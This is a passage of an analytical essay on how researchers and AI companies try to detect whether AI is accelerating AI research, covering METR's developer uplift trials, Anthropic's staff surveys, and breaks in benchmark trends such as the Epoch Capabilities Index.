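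TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate how much the selection mattered. Pooling all the published data gave a 6% reduction in time. The reduction was 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, 5% for other tasks, and an estimated 25% for the developer who benefited most. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the sample, which raised the overall estimate to about 20%, or a 1.25x speedup.

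TFD deliberately uses values that favour a high speedup, and does not offer the result as a best guess. But the method can't estimate speedups far beyond the range seen among the participants who stayed. The developer who avoided 20-hour tasks was describing a tenfold speedup, and if that was even roughly accurate, nothing in the sample resembles what was missing.

The figures could also overstate AI's value. Some developers told METR that they had begun to choose different tasks that suited agents, and the hours saved on such tasks can exaggerate the value gained. In a May note on this problem, METR (2026) explains that time savings on people's old tasks might be expected to understate the true uplift, but that estimates can be too high when they are based on the tasks people bring to an AI. METR thinks the task lists in both of its trials probably mixed tasks that developers would have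 chosen without AI with tasks they chose because they had it. The raw estimates may therefore be a lower limit on the time saved but not on the value gained.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models bring "material acceleration" but that the trial method is "now unreliable". The first conclusion seems right about the direction of the effect, but the trial supports almost no particular estimate of its size.

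### What a trial can contribute to early detection

By the time a trial's results are published, people have already begun to replace the tools it tested. Developers did most of the first trial's tasks in February and March 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and the paper came out in July. If the time horizon of the best models doubled every 135 days, as Greenblatt estimates, it nearly doubled between those months and publication. The follow-up took another half year and ended without a usable number. Anyone still reassured by the slowdown at the end of 2025 would have been relying on evidence about models two or three generations old.

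Despite the wide intervals, a trial of this size could easily distinguish a company with a researcher uplift near 5.3x from one where AI barely helped, if the participants and tasks were representative. Under Greenblatt's assumptions, doubling the overall pace of progress takes an uplift of about 5.3x, and the highest speedup within any of METR's intervals is 1.61x.

These trials become less representative as AI becomes more useful. With a task speedup of 1.1x, a developer loses little by doing half their work without AI. At 5x, each task without AI takes five times as long, and few people will volunteer for that. METR also expects trials to become more expensive because working without AI takes extra effort. An AI company could order its staff to take part, but at 5x it would lose four fifths of their output whenever they worked on control-group tasks, while competing with other companies.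 Trials therefore work best when the speedup is too small to worry about, and tend to fail before it approaches a threshold.

Even willing participants may become a poor baseline. Rush noted, in a reply that Willison quotes, that heavy use of AI could make developers worse at working without it. The measured speedup would then grow because the control group had become slower. This growth would be a false alarm for a company that wants to know whether research has sped up.

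None of METR's participants was doing AI research in these trials. AI researchers often write short experimental scripts from scratch, which resembles the web server exercise, but they also maintain large training systems that are more like the old open-source projects. The trials can't show the net effect of AI tools across both kinds of work, and they don't cover choosing experiments or waiting for computing power.

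### Whether the refusals were a signal

O'Reilly's commentary *Coding was never a bottleneck* argues that what happened to the follow-up may be more revealing than the original result. The argument has some merit. While METR was recruiting for the first trial, no developer told it they were worried about working without AI on half their tasks, though one said afterwards that this would probably keep them from taking part again. In the follow-up, enough developers raised this objection to spoil the experiment. METR could see that developers had come to rely more on AI before it had any estimate of how much they gained from it.

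The size of the change is hard to judge because METR cut the pay by two thirds at the same time. Someone who would work without AI for $150 an hour may well refuse at $50. Based on interviews and surveys, METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that the pay cut contributed.

Refusals also depend on what people believe and enjoy. The developers in the first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and 69% of them kept using Cursor afterwards. Some found the work less effortful with AI, even if it took longer. One was torn about joining METR's second trial, wanting to help but saying "I really like using AI!" So refusals could have become more common without AI making developers any faster.

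More seriously for detection, experimenters can't tell from a refusal how large the speedup is, because a developer might refuse to give up AI at 1.3x or at 5x. They could learn more by asking how much developers would have to be paid to give it up. METR asked a similar question in its 2026 survey, and the median respondent said they would sacrifice 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR regards the answers as weak evidence, partly because employers capture most of the value of faster work. It suggests also asking employers, and taking AI away from some respondents for a month so that the answers have consequences.

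If experimenters held the pay constant and asked the same group every few months, a rise in the price people put on giving up AI would probably be a useful leading indicator. Measuring it would be cheap and would not require many people to work without AI. A company could treat a sharp rise as a reason to investigate, but could not use it to calculate how close it was to a threshold.

### What replaced the trial

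METR proposed six alternatives in February 2026. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments at higher pay, give everyone the same task, or assign each developer to work either with or without AI instead of deciding this task by task. It could also observe how people use AI in their normal work, improve its questionnaires, or build more tests of agents working alone. As of mid-November, METR's *Notes*, its list of informal research updates, included several studies of these kinds but no rerun of the task-level trial.

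METR had already tried one form of observation. In a note published a week before the announcement, METR's Amy Deng (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff using Claude Code in January. A language model read each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful results without AI. Deng divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed something. The speedups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x.

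This method needs no control group and can give a result within weeks. But a model now estimates how long the work would have taken without AI, and Deng could check its estimates against only 34 human ones. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and usually higher. The transcripts also contain only work for which people chose to use AI, so they leave out meetings and other work that AI may not speed up at all. Deng therefore treats the figures as a soft upper limit on uplift, whereas METR treats those from the follow-up as a likely lower limit. A range from 1.04x to 13x is too wide to help a company much, even allowing for the different people and tasks.

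Deng also found that the person with the largest speedup ran the most agents at once, more than two on average. Trials that have developers do one task at a time could miss this kind of gain. The gain may be overstated, though, because people may give the additional agents less important work.

Economists can observe many more people by comparing companies that adopt AI at different times. Chen and Stratton (2026) did this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using records of coding, task tracking and meetings from 718 firms. Coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but output rose by less. With agents, code review took longer and more changes needed revision. This design avoids refusals, but it needs late adopters for comparison. AI companies are among the earliest users of their own tools, so they would be hard to study this way.

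Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), published in December, kept a control group by recruiting social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. It gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to Claude Code. Over six months, those 400 started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. Social science papers take a long time, so the extra projects may still lead to some.

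However, the control group also used AI. For example, 28% of them used it to check the robustness of results, compared with 39% of those who got Claude Code. Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% to 40% between March and October. The trial therefore compares more AI use with less, among people who had been slow to adopt it. An AI company that wanted to copy this design would struggle to find such people among its own researchers.

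METR adopted the fixed-task design in November 2026, in the pilot that compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 and found a 1.8x speedup. Giving everyone the same task prevents participants from holding back the tasks that AI does best, and using an older model as the comparison means nobody has to work without AI. But the design measures only how much better one model is than another. Estimating the speedup over no AI at all would require multiplying the results of several such comparisons, along with their errors. This may be acceptable for detection, because a company that repeated the test for each new model would see whether the gain from one model to the next was growing.

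Others have proposed dropping the comparison group. The post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests a set of about 50 tasks, each with an estimate of how long it would take someone without AI, such as 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter. Engineers would do the tasks with each new model. At an average of one hour per task, this would cost around $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in AI research. The method would be fast enough to keep up with model releases, but every result would depend on the time estimates, and there may be nobody willing to check an 80-hour estimate by doing the work.

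Questionnaires cost even less to run. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, although its own first trial had given the clearest reason to doubt self-reports. By November, METR had also assessed Anthropic from the inside, which let it look for acceleration in the company's internal data instead of asking anyone to work without AI.

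## Late 2025 to autumn 2026: asking staff how much AI helps them

Anthropic began to rely on the opinions of its staff because its tests had become too easy for its models. It had used a set of automated research tasks to rule out worrying levels of AI R&D ability, and had based the pass marks on how long an expert would need. One task is to speed up code that trains a small language model, and a fourfold speedup counts as four to eight hours of human work. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, averaged 16.5x. Opus 4.6 averaged 34x, and Mythos Preview 52x. In the system card for Mythos Preview (the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks), Anthropic acknowledged that the tasks no longer provided evidence that its models fell short of the threshold.

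Asking the staff is an obvious substitute, because they use the models on real research, including the vague and messy work that tests leave out, and a questionnaire takes little time to run. Anthropic included an "internal model use survey" among its autonomy evaluations for Opus 4.5, and the survey became the main evidence for Opus 4.6.

### Sixteen answers about Opus 4.6

Anthropic asked 16 staff whether Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (L4 at the company) within three months, assuming only modest improvements to the tools and software around the model. Eleven chose the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five gave other answers.

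Anthropic then asked those five what they had meant. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold as defined. It also expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous in the future". In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that a model unable to easily do an entry-level researcher's job posed very little risk of automating research in any field.

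In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It considered the coarse answers a significant problem. Someone who gave the model a 1% chance of replacing an entry-level researcher would have ticked the same box as someone who gave it 45%. If all 16 had put the chance at 45%, the result would have been unanimous in Anthropic's favour, although few people would call that very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage.

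METR also doubted that staff could judge this well, because the developers in its 2025 trial had misjudged how AI affected their own speed. It especially doubted that people who had spent little time with a model could estimate what the model might do with better tools.

The questionnaire's wording may have lowered the answers. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the stricter level of safeguards in its safety policy, and told staff at the top of the form that their answers were a main input to ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated this a minor issue and recommended neutral wording.

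The follow-up conversations had a similar bias. Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied a higher risk, so it could discover that someone had overrated the model but not that someone had underrated it. People may also find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

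However, one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted them as a no. METR treated this as a significant issue in its original review, but dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the risk report. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a conversation, and one did not say.

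METR considered the small sample a minor weakness. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all had said no, a substantial minority of its researchers could have disagreed. If 17% disagreed, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in 20.

METR objected that research can speed up well before AI automates all of it, and this objection would apply even to a perfect survey. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people decided what to study, staff could still truthfully answer that the model could not replace a colleague. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that ruling out full automation was enough to consider the risk low.

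### Why METR agreed anyway

METR's own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields by itself. People outside Anthropic had also used the model for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a scientific discipline. Anthropic privately shared further evidence, including capability scores and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this useful but not sufficient, and would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the risk report.

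Much of the reassurance thus came from evidence that did not exist when Anthropic released the model. METR's formal review ran from 6 March to 27 April. By the time it ended, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review did not cover. Months of uneventful public use also can't provide reassurance about a model that a company uses only internally, which may be the one accelerating its research.

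Anthropic repeated the replacement question for Mythos Preview with 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding tools. For Opus 4.6, the numbers had fallen after Anthropic discussed the question with respondents. Anthropic suspected the same would happen for Mythos Preview, but did not hold those discussions.

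Five of 18 is a slightly smaller share than the five of 16 who first gave high answers about Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview was much more capable. The samples are too small to prove anything, but the answers might plausibly change little as models improve. As AI takes over parts of an entry-level job, people may come to define the job by what remains, such as managing a week of ambiguous work or knowing what the organisation needs. Staff listed both among Mythos Preview's weaknesses. If people do redefine the job this way, they could keep answering "no" until very late, which would make the question a poor leading indicator.

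In the end, Anthropic relied mainly on its experience of using Mythos Preview every day. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides such questions under the company's safety policy, talked to staff, watched them work, and judged on that basis that the model was not close to replacing researchers. Anthropic conceded that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement.

### Why a gain in speed overstates a gain in value

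A survey can also ask for a number, such as how much more productive AI makes someone. This should give earlier warning, because the number can rise long before AI replaces anyone. But "productive" has several very different meanings.

METR illustrates this with a hypothetical engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours writing code changes. A document takes an hour with or without AI. A code change takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. Before AI, the engineer finished four documents and 0.8 code changes a day, and now finishes four of each.

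If someone asks how long today's work would have taken without AI, the engineer adds four hours for the documents and 20 for the code and answers 24 hours. That work was done in eight hours, so the speedup appears to be 3x. But without AI the engineer wouldn't have chosen to write so much code. A day's work from before AI, four documents and 0.8 code changes, would now take 4.8 hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.67x.

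The gain in value lies between these figures. METR assumes that value is the square root of documents times code changes, so each extra code change adds less value if the number of documents stays the same. Value then rises from √(4 × 0.8) = 1.79 to √(4 × 4) = 4, a gain of 2.24x. METR shows that this ordering holds whenever people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to produce the most value. If they misjudge how much AI helps, the order can change.

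The more AI speeds up coding, the more the measures differ. METR calculated the 2x and 5x cases, and the other two rows of the table apply the same formulas to larger speedups.

| Speedup on code changes | Speedup on old tasks | Gain in value | Speedup on new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.41x | 1.50x |
| 5x | 1.67x | 2.24x | 3.00x |
| 7x | 1.75x | 2.65x | 4.00x |
| 23x | 1.92x | 4.80x | 12.00x |

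METR's staff call a task a "Cadillac task" if people do it only because AI has made it easy, and it adds little value. One such task can account for most of an estimated speedup. If a researcher spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI helps with nothing else, the speedup on that week's tasks is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were presumably valuable, but Anthropic lists them among work that would not have happened without AI, so counting them as four years of saved labour would overstate the gain.

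### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people and tried to measure value separately from speed. The participants included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR found them through GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so those who did may have had unusual views about AI. METR paid about 70% of the participants, $200 each on average.

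The respondents had been programming for an average of 12 years but had used coding agents for only seven months. METR asked them one question about speed and three about value: how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have had to hire, and what fraction of the value they would still have produced without AI.

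The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. METR had correctly predicted that speed gains would exceed value gains, but it had expected a wider gap because it thought more people would have taken on very different tasks.

Respondents also showed some confusion. Someone who would have needed two months to match last month's work without AI should also say that they would have produced half the value in one month without it, but answers to these two questions were noticeably inconsistent. METR had also expected higher numbers when it asked about copies, since several people lose time coordinating, but did not clearly find this. Much of the range from 1.4x to 2x may therefore come from how the questions were worded.

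METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. The March 2025 estimate agrees with what developers in METR's 2025 trial believed, which suggests that people's impressions are stable. It doesn't suggest that they are accurate, because the developers in the trial were wrong.

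People who used AI more, had more experience with it, or used Claude Code or Codex reported larger gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this made the estimates more accurate. They could also have overcorrected, or have jobs in which AI helps less.

These modest answers about value are consistent with the time savings of up to 13x that METR had estimated from its staff's Claude Code transcripts, because those transcripts cover only work that staff chose to give to an agent. If METR had instead asked staff how much time they saved when using Claude, some might have given very high answers.

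METR also looked closely at the seven respondents who claimed a value gain of at least 10x on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions did not match what it believed agents could do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, although METR thought the benefit was in quantity rather than value. It had too little information to judge the other two.

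The seven cases are a small sample, and METR chose them because they were extreme, so they are weak evidence about someone who reports a twofold gain. They do suggest that companies could easily check a report of a tenfold gain by asking to see what the person has produced.

### From 2x to 12x at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff began reporting large gains earlier, but the questions and the groups changed from one model to the next.

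| Period | Model | Respondents | Reported uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Median 2x, mean above 3x |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | 1.3x to 8x, mean 2.5x |
| March 2026 | Mythos Preview | 130 staff from research teams | Median about 4x |
| Autumn 2026 | Internal models | Informal reports | About 12x |

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic expressed the answers as productivity gains, which ranged from 30% to 700% with a mean of 152%. The mean was lower than for Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.6 was the better model. The drop means little with so few respondents. If one of 16 respondents changed their answer from a 100% gain to a 700% gain, the mean would rise by 37.5 percentage points.

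The March 2026 poll is the best of the series. Its median respondent estimated producing "around 4x as much output with Mythos Preview" as without any AI models. Anthropic says the comparison was for "the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". If respondents followed this instruction strictly, they left out Cadillac tasks and estimated something close to the speedup on old tasks. By METR's ordering, the gain in value would then be at least 4x.

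They probably did not. METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would have taken without AI. Even if the project stays the same, the tasks within it can change. A researcher may now run ten analyses where two used to be enough, and count all ten at full value.

Anthropic expected the true uplift in March to be somewhat lower than 4x, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the question's exact meaning. But Anthropic also wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that the figure was consistent with its own experience of the model. In the Redwood Research post on the poll, Greenblatt found it unclear what Anthropic meant by productivity uplift and how far it endorsed the number as an institution. Greenblatt wrote that a true fourfold gain would be reason to expect powerful AI much sooner.

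Under Greenblatt's constants, a 4x uplift raises the overall pace of progress to about 1.8x, close to a doubling. If the real uplift was 2x, the pace rises to only 1.3x. Different interpretations of a single survey question therefore put Anthropic either near its threshold in the spring or still some way off.

The 12x figure comes from informal reports. Cotra wrote in November that Anthropic's staff "say they are now getting a ~12x uplift from the use of internal models", and noted that this was close to her own separate estimate. Unlike the March poll, these reports had no fixed question or known sample, so the rise from 4x to 12x may partly reflect who was speaking and what they had in mind.

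### How much to discount the answers

All these numbers are probably too high, as the developers' own estimates were in METR's 2025 trial. Surveys in general have also produced higher estimates than field experiments. This is weaker evidence of overestimation than it seems, because most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when the models were better.

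Anthropic's own checks gave similar results to METR's. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some staff claimed that it had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic followed up, each contribution seemed to be real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic looked only into positive claims, so it could not have found contributions that staff had underrated. Employees may also be biased in favor of their own company's product.

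A biased measure can still show a trend. If people always report twice the true uplift, a rise in their reports from 4x to 12x means the true uplift rose from 2x to 6x. Both tripled, so a company watching for acceleration could detect the tripling without knowing the size of the bias.

But the bias probably grows as the models improve. In METR's example of documents and code, an engineer who counts the hours saved on new tasks reports 4x when the gain in value is 2.65x, and 12x when it is 4.8x. The reported figure triples, while the gain in value rises by a factor of only 1.8. Under Greenblatt's rule, these gains in value correspond to an overall pace of progress of about 1.5x and 1.9x. The example is far too simple to serve as an estimate for Anthropic, but it shows that a report of 12x could be badly inflated even if the company's pace of progress had nearly doubled.

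Heavily discounting the reports did not work well either. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before it found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. If Greenblatt meant the overall pace, those constants imply a researcher uplift of about 1.4x to 2x, at most half of what Anthropic's staff had reported in March. Mowshowitz thought the readers who were surprised should have paid more attention to people inside the companies, who had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up.

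The argument has some merit, but the surveys would not have given a clear warning. In November 2025, a month after METR dates the start of the faster pace, heavy users at Anthropic reported a median uplift of 2x. Even if that figure were accurate, by Greenblatt's rule it would raise the overall pace to only about 1.3x. Reported uplift rose sharply in March, several months before METR's assessment. That was early enough to justify a closer look, but nobody could have calculated from the reports when progress would double.

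Companies could run better surveys at little cost. METR recommends that they define the question carefully in terms of value, survey enough people, and ask managers or staff who study productivity, because they may judge AI's benefits more soberly than the people using it. METR also wants to survey the same participants repeatedly, so that it could compare the 2.5x they predicted for March 2027 with what they report then.

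METR still used staff opinions as evidence when it assessed Anthropic from August to October 2026. Over 11 weeks, its team reviewed employee surveys and interviewed about 15 staff, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team also had company data on computing power, staffing and the performance of unreleased models, so it did not have to rely on employees' opinions to judge how fast the models were improving.

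## Spring 2026: looking for acceleration in the scores of released models

People outside an AI company usually can't survey its staff or test its unreleased models, but they can see how its released models score on benchmarks. If AI is speeding up research, models should eventually improve faster, and a chart of scores against release dates should bend upward. In spring 2026 analysts were looking for such a bend, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, seemed like it might be the start of one.

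### How the ECI places models on one scale

No single benchmark can show a long trend, because models soon saturate it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a longer period by linking benchmarks. If several models have taken both an old test and a newer one, their results show how much harder the newer one is, so models that took only one of the two can be placed on the same scale. The index includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

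Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects the scale to test results:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how sharply the benchmark separates models near that level. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

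Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the benchmark scores alone, without release dates or computing power, so the method doesn't force the trend to be straight. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other index score is relative to those two. Benchmark scores close to 0% or 100% reveal little about a model, so the index includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%.

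An analyst can look for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores of record-setting models, joined at the date that fits best, and comparing the slopes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, using artificial data in which the pace doubled at a known date. They detected the doubling within two to three months when noise was moderate and every model sped up. Detection took about four times as long at the highest noise level as at the lowest.

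The test also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran it on data without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Suppose an analyst checks 100 periods, and the pace of progress really doubles in ten of them. Even if the test catches all ten, it also raises about 34 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms are real. Ho and colleagues recommend using the test to decide what to investigate further. Epoch AI adds that the test assumes one sharp break, whereas a real acceleration might be gradual.

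### A speedup in 2024 that AI did not cause

On real data, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024. The pace after it was 1.95 times the pace before, just under the doubling they had set as their criterion. They published this in December 2025, 20 months after the break. METR had reported signs of faster growth in time horizons in March 2025, but that was still 11 months after the break. Even a forecaster who extended the ECI trend in September 2024 would have somewhat underestimated the following year's progress.

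Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined the question more thoroughly, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch AI took eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date, and fitted them to the earlier data. It checked how well they predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Its main conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data, which it tried partly because frequent releases can look like faster progress.

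The first three measures had sped up. Across them, two straight lines described the scores best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI updated the comparison in September 2026 and found that the record score had risen by 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year with earlier kinds of model.

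WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused on training models for these conditions. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Abilities outside these areas may have improved less.

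Several other curves predicted the three measures nearly as well as the two straight lines did. The two lines imply that progress sped up once and then continued at a constant, faster rate, while an exponential or hyperbolic curve implies that it is still speeding up. The difference matters for a warning system, but the data could show only that the rate of progress had changed, not whether it was still changing.

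AI assistance is a poor explanation for the break. In early 2024 the best models had time horizons well under an hour, and METR's trial a year later found that better models slowed experienced programmers down. Epoch AI instead points to several changes, all devised by people, that companies made within a few months of each other: they used more reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power when answering, and trained them to reason in text.

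A company that had treated a doubled pace as proof of AI-driven research would therefore have raised a false alarm in 2024. A company could also miss a real contribution from AI. If AI began to help a lot just as another source of progress ran out, the trend could stay straight while AI did more and more of the work.

### The jump in April 2026

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, less than three months after Opus 4.5, and announced the much stronger Mythos Preview two months later. On Anthropic's internal version of the index, the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview looked like about six months of progress in two months. Benjamin Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether AI had begun to accelerate its own development.

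Epoch AI had not published a score for Mythos Preview when Todd wrote. Outside estimates put it at about 161, close to the public trend, though Todd had heard that this was probably slightly too high. Todd wondered which version of the index to trust. A reader replied that the outside estimate was only a conversion of Anthropic's own figures. The same data therefore put Mythos Preview far above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models but close to the trend of the best models from any company.

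Both can be true because Anthropic had been behind. In Epoch AI's September data, Opus 4.5 was about 4.3 points below the line for record-setting models, and Opus 4.6 was 2.2 points below. A company that is behind can improve unusually fast for a while just by catching up.

Todd considered four explanations for the jump. First, it could be a fluke, or partly a matter of catching up. Second, Anthropic could have used an unusually large amount of computing power to train the model, which would fit with its price, about five times its predecessor's. Third, models might have started to learn general skills for long tasks, which would make each further increase in task length easier. Fourth, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to progress three times as fast. Todd found the first two most plausible but could not rule out the others.

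A company that scales up one training run by an unusual amount gets some of its future progress early, so its next models should drift back towards the old trend. If AI is speeding up the research instead, the gap between new models and the old trend should keep growing.

Todd doubted the last explanation mainly because he thought researcher uplift was too small. He cited Greenblatt's estimate that Mythos Preview raised researchers' productivity by about 1.6x, rather than the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported. A 1.6x uplift would speed up overall progress by about 1.2x, and the models available while Anthropic was developing Mythos Preview were weaker. By Greenblatt's rule, tripling the overall pace would take an uplift of more than 10x, and staff had reported a mean of 2.5x for Opus 4.6. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to its human researchers.

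One of Todd's suggestions was to check whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. The first two models to set a public record after the announcement of Mythos Preview were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in April and Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. They were 1.6 and 0.5 points above Epoch AI's line, well within the normal range, so on this evidence the industry as a whole had not sped up.

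Anthropic's own models, by contrast, had scores that rose faster after September 2025. They gained 12.9 points a year on the public index from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then 22.4 points a year, or 1.7 times as much, from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5. METR later found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled after October 2025, so the public scores contained slight evidence of this by June. But that evidence depends heavily on the last model in the series, and catching up with other developers or a larger training run could have produced the same pattern.

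### Why released models give late evidence

AI's help with research can show up in these scores only after the company trains a new model that includes the improvements. Mythos Preview came only two months after Opus 4.6, so much of the work on it was probably done before Opus 4.6 was available to help.

A company may use a new model internally before anyone outside can test it. Anthropic's staff answered the survey about Mythos Preview in March, before the model was announced. On 9 June, Fable 5 became the first Anthropic model to set a record on the public index since reasoning models appeared. Someone who relied on that index would have seen Anthropic take the lead about three months after its staff began reporting a fourfold uplift.

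New records are also rare. In Epoch AI's September data, 13 reasoning models set a record in the 21 months from September 2024 to June 2026, or one every seven to eight weeks. The longest gap lasted three and a half months. An analyst checking whether the pace changed in the last three months may have only one or two new data points.

Each of those points is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is more than five months of progress at the current rate. The interval for o1, released in December 2024, is less than half as wide. A company's choice of which models to release also affects the record. In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and, on the same day, GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored about two points higher. If OpenAI had not released the Pro version, the record would have been lower by about seven weeks of progress.

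Companies also train their models for the kinds of work that benchmarks measure, and they don't all choose the same kinds. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test of geography from images. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports separate indices for math and software engineering. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an overall score of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. Software engineering is probably closer to AI R&D than competition mathematics is, so the highest overall score can rise without a similar gain in the skills that speed up research, or stay on trend while those skills improve quickly.

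### Illustration: how long a doubled pace stays hidden

Suppose the record had been rising by 14 points a year and the pace doubled to 28 on 9 June 2026, the last date in Epoch AI's fitted trend. The record would be 3.5 points above the old trend after three months and 7 points above it after six. The table compares these gaps with Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record-setting model's score if the old trend continued.

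| Time since the change | Old trend | Doubled pace | Top of the 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 163.1 | 164.3 | 168.3 |
| 3 months | 165.5 | 169.0 | 171.1 |
| 5 months | 167.9 | 173.7 | 173.9 |
| 6 months | 169.1 | 176.1 | 175.3 |

For the first five months, a typical model on the faster path would still score within the range that Epoch AI expects without acceleration. A model that scored below the faster path could fall within that range even later. If models scatter around the faster path as much as around the old one, a single new record would be almost certain to fall outside the range only after about eight months.

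An analyst could reasonably become suspicious earlier. The 13 records since September 2024 are all within about 2.2 points of the line, so a model 3.5 points above it would be further away than any of them. This comparison somewhat overstates how unusual that model would be, because Epoch AI fitted the line to those same records. The 90% range is wider because it also allows for uncertainty in the scores and in the trend. Ho and colleagues detected doublings in two to three months by accepting frequent false alarms, and an analyst who wants fewer false alarms has to wait longer.

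These delays begin only when models that benefited from the faster research are released. If AI speeds up research in January and the first such model appears in June, even a test with a three-month delay would not detect the speedup until September.

### Whether every point is worth the same

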